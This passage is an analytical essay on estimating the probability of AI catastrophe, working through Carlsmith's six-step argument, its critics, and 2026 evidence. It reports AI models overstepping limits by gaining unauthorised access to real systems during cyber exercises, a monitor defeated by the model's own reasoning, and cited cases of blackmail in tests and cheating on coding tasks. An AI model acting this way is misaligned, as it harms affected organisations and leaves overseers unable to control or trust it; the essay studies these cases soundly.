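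### Revisions about timing and revisions about danger

Several forecasters changed their views sharply in 2026, mostly about when powerful AI would arrive. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November, the AI Futures Project said that all its authors now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. They had changed their forecasts mainly because they estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of such AI arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

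Expecting dangerous AI sooner can raise someone's estimate of near-term risk without changing her estimate for the century. The probability of catastrophe by a given year is roughly the probability that dangerous AI arrives in time, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does. Suppose she puts the probability of catastrophe given arrival at 20%. If she raises the chance of arrival within ten years from 50% to 90%, her ten-year estimate goes from 10% to 18%. But if she was already 95% sure that such AI would arrive by 2100, and still is, her estimate for the century stays at 19%.

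The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12% chance of catastrophe. If powerful AI were certain to arrive by then, the catastrophe estimate would rise only to about 0.13%. Evidence that powerful AI is coming early should therefore barely change this sceptic's estimate, unless it also undermines the belief that centuries will pass between powerful AI and AI that displaces humans. One sceptic said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, so evidence that AI will displace humans sooner would matter a great deal to someone with that view.

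Faster AI progress can also increase the danger itself by leaving less time for safety research and new laws. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel seems to agree, since its median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who accepted both figures and raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should raise her overall estimate from 3.6% to 6.8%. In 2026 the panel answered questions about arrival dates in one round and questions about catastrophe in the next, which makes its revisions easier to interpret. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the round on arrival dates.

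The clearest changes of mind about the danger are still those of the three concerned participants who became less worried in 2023 because governments and the public had started to pay attention. By the same reasoning, anyone who lowered an estimate because they expected strict rules and cautious companies should raise it again if the rules turn out weak or the companies drop their promises, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

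## Arguments and evidence about how AI could cause catastrophe

If someone has given a probability for each step toward catastrophe, a reader can calculate how much an objection to one step should lower the total. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, gave such probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate how likely humanity was to permanently lose power by 2070 to AI systems that nobody could control. He considered systems that would outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do.

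Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have happened. The last column gives a reason for doubt about each step.

| Step | Probability | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | AI may progress more slowly |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Ordinary training and testing may remove most of the tendency |
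| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures should put people on guard first |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | People may contain the damage |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, so the table shows his estimates from a year earlier.

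If a critic convinces a reader to lower the probability of the third step from 40% to 20%, the reader's total halves, from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving the probability of any other step, early or late in the sequence, would have the same effect. An objection that lowers the third step only to 35%, however clever, reduces the total only to 4.5%.

New evidence can also raise the probability of a step in Carlsmith's argument. AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks, and many forecasters expect far more capable ones within a few years. A reader who assigns 95% to each of the first two steps and keeps Carlsmith's other figures would put the overall risk at 9%, even though she has learned nothing about whether such systems would be dangerous.

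Carlsmith also tried low and high probabilities for the steps, and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He noted that most of the people he talks to about these issues are already worried, and said he had tried to allow for this, if only hazily. Someone who lowers his 5% estimate for that reason may therefore be repeating an adjustment he already made.

### Whether long chains of steps give answers that are too low

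Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps biases the estimate downward, because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, so an author can lower an estimate just by splitting the same scenario into more steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

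Multiplying the separate probabilities of each step is most misleading when the steps have a common cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is hard to align and an 80% chance that it is easy. Each of three steps has a 90% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 25% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 38% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives a 5.5% chance that all three happen. The right answer is about 16%, because the first step happening is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the later steps more likely. The correct figures to multiply are 38% for the first step, 56% for the second given the first, and 75% for the third given the first two.

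Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier steps hold, so his method allows for common causes, but it is harder to tell whether he raised the later figures enough. To check, he rewrote the argument in three steps and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%. The answer was again about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six steps. Soares gave the same three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which comes to 77%, and his quick figures for all six came to 69%. Doubling the number of steps therefore lowered Soares's answer by eight points, but he and Carlsmith were more than 60 points apart on either version. Most of their disagreement is about AI and how people will handle it, rather than the number of steps.

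Carlsmith also answers that some outcomes do require several things to happen. His example is a prediction that lightning will strike you next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Estimating the probability of that in a single step would only hide how unlikely it is.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argues that survival, rather than ruin, requires many things to happen. For example, a leading organisation needs enough time to make its system safe, researchers need to notice every lethal problem in advance, and nobody can leak the technology to a less careful group. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. But he concedes that these successes are correlated, since a competent civilisation would manage most of them, so survival is more likely than the product of their probabilities. However many problems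 he lists, he can't reasonably put the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. One reader objected that the list leaves out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which Soares treats as nearly certain.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a similar complaint about Carlsmith's framing. The reviewer would start from what it takes to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and suspects that starting from the catastrophe leads people to underestimate the risk.

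A reader can partly correct for a badly chosen list by asking what it might have left out. Carlsmith's six steps describe only one route to catastrophe, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on the risk. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six steps. In their work on "AI survival stories", the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead list ways humanity could survive. For example, AI might stop improving, or people might ban it, align it, or reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They then estimate the chance that all of these fail. Leonard Dung pointed out that humanity might survive in some way they hadn't listed, which makes their estimate an upper bound.

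Cappelen and colleagues accept this but think the error is small. Someone predicting whether a friend will come to a party can list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and will seldom be far wrong. But people know a lot about why their friends miss parties, while nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence. The bounds also hold only if the probabilities in each list are right.

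### Objections about goals and power

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* contains some of the best objections to individual steps. One is that a system can be useful without pursuing any goal very hard. Businesses may be satisfied with software that is closer to a set of good habits than to an agent with one overriding aim. This was a stronger reason to doubt the second step in 2022 than it is now, because companies have since built agents that pursue an assigned task for hours, though wanting to finish a task is still very different from wanting to control the future.

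Grace also doubts that an AI's values would be disastrously different from ours. Image generators learned to draw convincing faces from examples, without anyone writing a description of a face, and perhaps AI systems can learn human values in the same way. That would address the earlier worry that a tiny omission in a description of human values would ruin the result, just as leaving the nose out of a description of a face would produce a bad face.

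An example from Carlsmith suggests a reply to Grace. If programmers build a system to lose at chess, it won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even after it learns what people mean by "good". An AI can understand human values without adopting them. That is true, but it only partly answers Grace, because an image generator not only understands faces but also produces them, since training rewarded it for doing so. The remaining question is whether training can make a system act on good values as reliably, including in situations the training never covered.

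Grace also objects that humans dominate other species because they cooperate and pass on knowledge, not because individuals are so clever. Carlsmith grants that a single uneducated human might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. But copies of an AI system might share information and coordinate much better than groups of people do, so the objection is a reason to think that individual intelligence matters less, but not that AI would be less powerful.

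Grace's broadest objection is that the argument would also apply to corporations, which haven't destroyed humanity even though they can do things that no individual can and pursue profit, which is not the same as human welfare. One answer, from Carlsmith's report, is that corporations consist of people, whose abilities limit what corporations can do and whose values guide it. The comparison will become less reassuring if companies replace most of their staff with AI.

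Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that many different goals would lead an agent to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems and applies them to two well-known models, one by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and the other by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorems support the case for catastrophe only if the systems people actually build would pursue power far enough to disempower everyone, which doesn't follow from power being useful to them.

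The philosopher Rory Svarc similarly notes that countries constantly seek power and have conflicting goals but don't usually exterminate one another. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but reply that countries deter one another because they are roughly equal in strength, and people might have no way to deter a far stronger AI. They add that an AI would have more reason to resist if people kept deleting it and replacing it with better models. Even so, their estimate only requires the argument about power to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. A reader who finds Thorstad convincing should therefore lower Soares's estimate a lot and theirs very little.

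### The charge that nobody can test the case

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company, Mechanize, and begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They have an interest in showing that it won't. That is only a reason to look for evidence they left out, because the essay's arguments are about how AI systems learn, and readers can check them without knowing who pays the authors.

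Yudkowsky and Soares's best argument is that natural selection favoured people who had descendants but produced people who like ice cream, which nobody could have predicted. They expect AI training to produce equally unpredictable preferences. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments, changes every part of the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like upbringing. A child who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

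This considerably weakens the analogy with evolution, but it doesn't show that training gives a system the motives people want. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the passage the essay quotes, many different goals could make an AI act friendly in training, and those goals could lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. Upbringing has the same limitation. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply by LessWrong user S.K., points out that societies have had little success teaching people to avoid sex outside marriage.

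Yudkowsky and Soares also cite bad behavior by AI systems, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and praise for Hitler, as evidence that these systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behavior is rare and all too human. S.K. replies that some chatbots have developed an obsession with spirals, which is not very human, and that human drives would be bad enough, since ordinary people have taken part in genocide. The second reply is better, because resembling humans is only modest reassurance that an AI far more powerful than any person would be harmless.

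The title of Barnett and colleagues' essay refers to a different objection, about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence from everyday AI use. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is poor evidence about an AI's motives, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which they say nobody should believe without specific evidence.

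The comparison fails in one respect, because no AI has yet had the chance to take over the world. The colleague could have poisoned the office on any of a hundred earlier occasions, so a hundred harmless batches of cookies are good evidence that the colleague won't. The fact that no AI has taken over is almost no evidence about whether one would if it could. However, AI systems have had millions of chances to cause smaller harms and usually don't take them, which is some evidence that training works.

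Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a theory about superintelligence need not predict what happens before it. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* thinks this goes too far, because a theory of the climate in 2100 doesn't predict tomorrow's weather but does predict something about 2040 and 2070, and people would distrust it if it didn't. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to Mechanize, accepts that the arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable but argues that they may still be right. If they are unfalsifiable, a person's estimate of the risk depends mostly on her prior and on how much she trusts theory.

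If so, neither side can use today's systems selectively. Someone who says friendly chatbots are no evidence against her theory can't count unfriendly ones as strong evidence for it, unless she explains why they are more likely if the theory is true. A sceptic who considers the theory untestable can't say that friendly chatbots have refuted it.

### How many chances people will get

Barnett and colleagues expect people to make AI safe the way they made cars and aeroplanes safe, by releasing successive versions and correcting the faults. They see no sharp line between an AI too weak to resist control and one that could destroy humanity. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, which will let people learn from what goes wrong.

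A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that a gradual transition changes less than it seems to, because at some point people still go from failures they can learn from to a failure that kills them, and whatever they learned before that point has to keep working after it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this to space probes. NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, and engineers could not go and fix it. Fuel and oxidiser had probably leaked into its pipes during eleven months in space and then exploded. Many probes have worked the first time, though, so the comparison supports worry about having only one attempt, but not near-certain failure.

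Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version of the hopeful view that they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which relies on people having several opportunities to step in before a catastrophe. If there were five checkpoints and each caught half of the dangerous systems that reached it, only about 3% would get through. This calculation has the same weakness as the earlier multiplication of steps, because the checkpoints may not fail independently. If one dangerous system in ten could deceive the inspectors at every checkpoint, about 13% would get through, and adding more checkpoints would never bring the figure below 10%.

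They also examine an Argument from Human Frailty, according to which the danger comes from human failings instead of the machines. This changes who is to blame for a catastrophe but not how likely it is. It also fits badly with the argument about checkpoints, because careless or greedy people make poor inspectors. Their third argument, the complaint about distraction, has no bearing on the size of the risk.

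Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what people would do after a frightening failure. Soares points to Covid-19, which cost trillions of dollars and still didn't lead governments to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that led countries such as the United States to build far less nuclear power. Given both examples, a probability near 0% or 100% for Carlsmith's fifth step seems hard to defend.

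People also need time to react. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Paul Christiano, long known for expecting gradual change, now gives only a 40% chance that AI will take off slowly. By "slowly" he means that some quantity, usually world output, will double over four years before it first doubles in one year. Anyone whose optimism about the fifth step relied on a slow transition should now be somewhat less optimistic.

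### The 2026 intrusions

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did because the exercises were configured wrongly. The assessment found two faults in the models. They explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

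These incidents bear mainly on Carlsmith's third and fourth steps. The table compares what two observers might have expected beforehand, one who thinks the danger is large and one who thinks it is small.

| Finding | Worried observer | Unworried observer | Which view it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models did real harm to complete a task | Expected this as models became more capable | Expected it to be very rare | Worried, slightly |
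| Models didn't hide what they did or pursue goals of their own | Thought such behaviour possible, perhaps only in later models | Expected this | Unworried, slightly |
| Tests before release missed the problem | Expected this | Expected tests to find serious faults | Worried, moderately |
| Newer models did better | Expected faults to persist or become harder to see | Expected this | Unworried, moderately |

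Anthropic measured the improvement by recreating the worst incident in a simulation. The model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about real-world behavior from the 30% figure.

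*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims and includes the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Some people fear that such a system would behave well during tests and badly afterwards. These incidents were close to the opposite, because models treated the real world as a test and behaved worse. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the situation, so stopping may have been luck.

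The worst case is more troubling because the model went on acting in much the same way even when Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of the company's monitors would probably have missed this incident too, since it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. That reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as unreal, so the same error defeated both the model's own judgment and the monitor, which might have seemed to be independent safeguards.

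The most direct evidence for Carlsmith's third step comes from how Anthropic chose this model. The company trained two versions, one of them on tasks that taught it to accept failure instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. It worried that these tasks made the model lazy. Employees found the other version much more usable, and its test results were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably made the model more misaligned. Carlsmith had predicted that developers might find the less safe system more attractive, and Anthropic did in a small way. An unworried observer can reply that Anthropic found the mistake and knows how to correct it. In a later experiment, more training of this kind lowered the model's average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, where 1 is best.

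Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But a first scan found signs of internet access in only about 9 million of them, and few of those would have tempted a model to do harm, so the search doesn't show that models misbehave only once in a hundred million opportunities. The four incidents also aren't independent evidence, since all of them arose in exercises that one outside company had built. The findings in the table roughly cancel out, and a reader who had already heard about milder versions of this behaviour should change her estimate only slightly.

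### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* summarises MIRI's main argument, which it disputes. According to this argument, developers will train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster. Later the same AI, or a much more intelligent successor, will have far more power, and nobody can predict how it will use that power. The third step of Carlsmith's argument therefore depends heavily on whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to very different ones.

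Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The training carried over even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. A model trained directly on cases like those in the test improved on the test but not on separate audits.

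An unworried observer would have predicted the first result, which should have surprised anyone who thinks that training only ever produces a superficial imitation of good behaviour. That makes it more informative than the last result, which a worried observer would have predicted. The last result is a reason not to rely on a test score alone, because a developer who did so could not have told the good method from the bad one.

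Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Worried observers would have expected this, while unworried ones would have hoped that good behaviour would usually carry over by now. Lindsey was describing what often happens, so his account is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods can work. Readers have to take his statement partly on trust because it summarises a team's experience.

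Even fairly informative results of this kind have a limited effect on the total. Suppose a reader gives the third step a probability of 40% and then sees evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The step rises to 50% and Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 6.4%. Equally strong evidence against the step would lower it to 31% and the total to 4%. If a reader thinks the results from Kutasov and colleagues and those from Lindsey are about equally strong evidence in opposite directions, her estimate should stay roughly the same.

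### The steps that are hard to test before the event

Researchers can study whether AI systems plan, whether companies want them, and whether training carries over. The later steps are harder to study, because the fourth requires failures that cost over a trillion dollars and the fifth requires people to fail to recover from them. Small incidents show something about how developers respond. After the 2026 intrusions, Anthropic added new tests and monitors and kept releasing models, which both observers could have predicted. Neither can infer much from this about how governments would respond to a system that was resisting them.

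Researchers also cannot yet reliably test one part of the third step. A system that would seize power if it could succeed might behave exactly like one that never would, as long as success is impossible. If so, evidence about their current behaviour has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Researchers can try to look inside the systems, but Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that monitors which translate its internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

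The next table shows how much the final probability depends on the last three steps. In it, a reader puts the first two steps at 95% each and accepts Carlsmith's 40% for the third, which gives a 36% chance that all three hold.

| Whose figures she uses for the last three steps | Chance that all three happen | Her total |
|---|---|---|
| An invented sceptic's | 1% | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith's | 25% | 9% |
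| Soares's | 90% | 33% |

Her total varies by a factor of about 90, even though her views on everything researchers can test today stay the same. Carlsmith, Soares and the sceptic can all give reasons for their figures, such as the response to Covid-19 or to Chernobyl. But someone has to judge how closely an AI disaster would resemble either, and she can't check that judgement against results. If she takes the judgement from someone else, that person's friends, interests and forecasting record are relevant to how far she should trust it.

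But they are relevant only to that part of the estimate. If she decides that Carlsmith's worried friends led him to make the combined chance of the last three steps twice as high as it should be, her total falls from 9% to 4.5%. She has no reason to cut it again for the first two steps, because she had already replaced his figures for those steps with her own.
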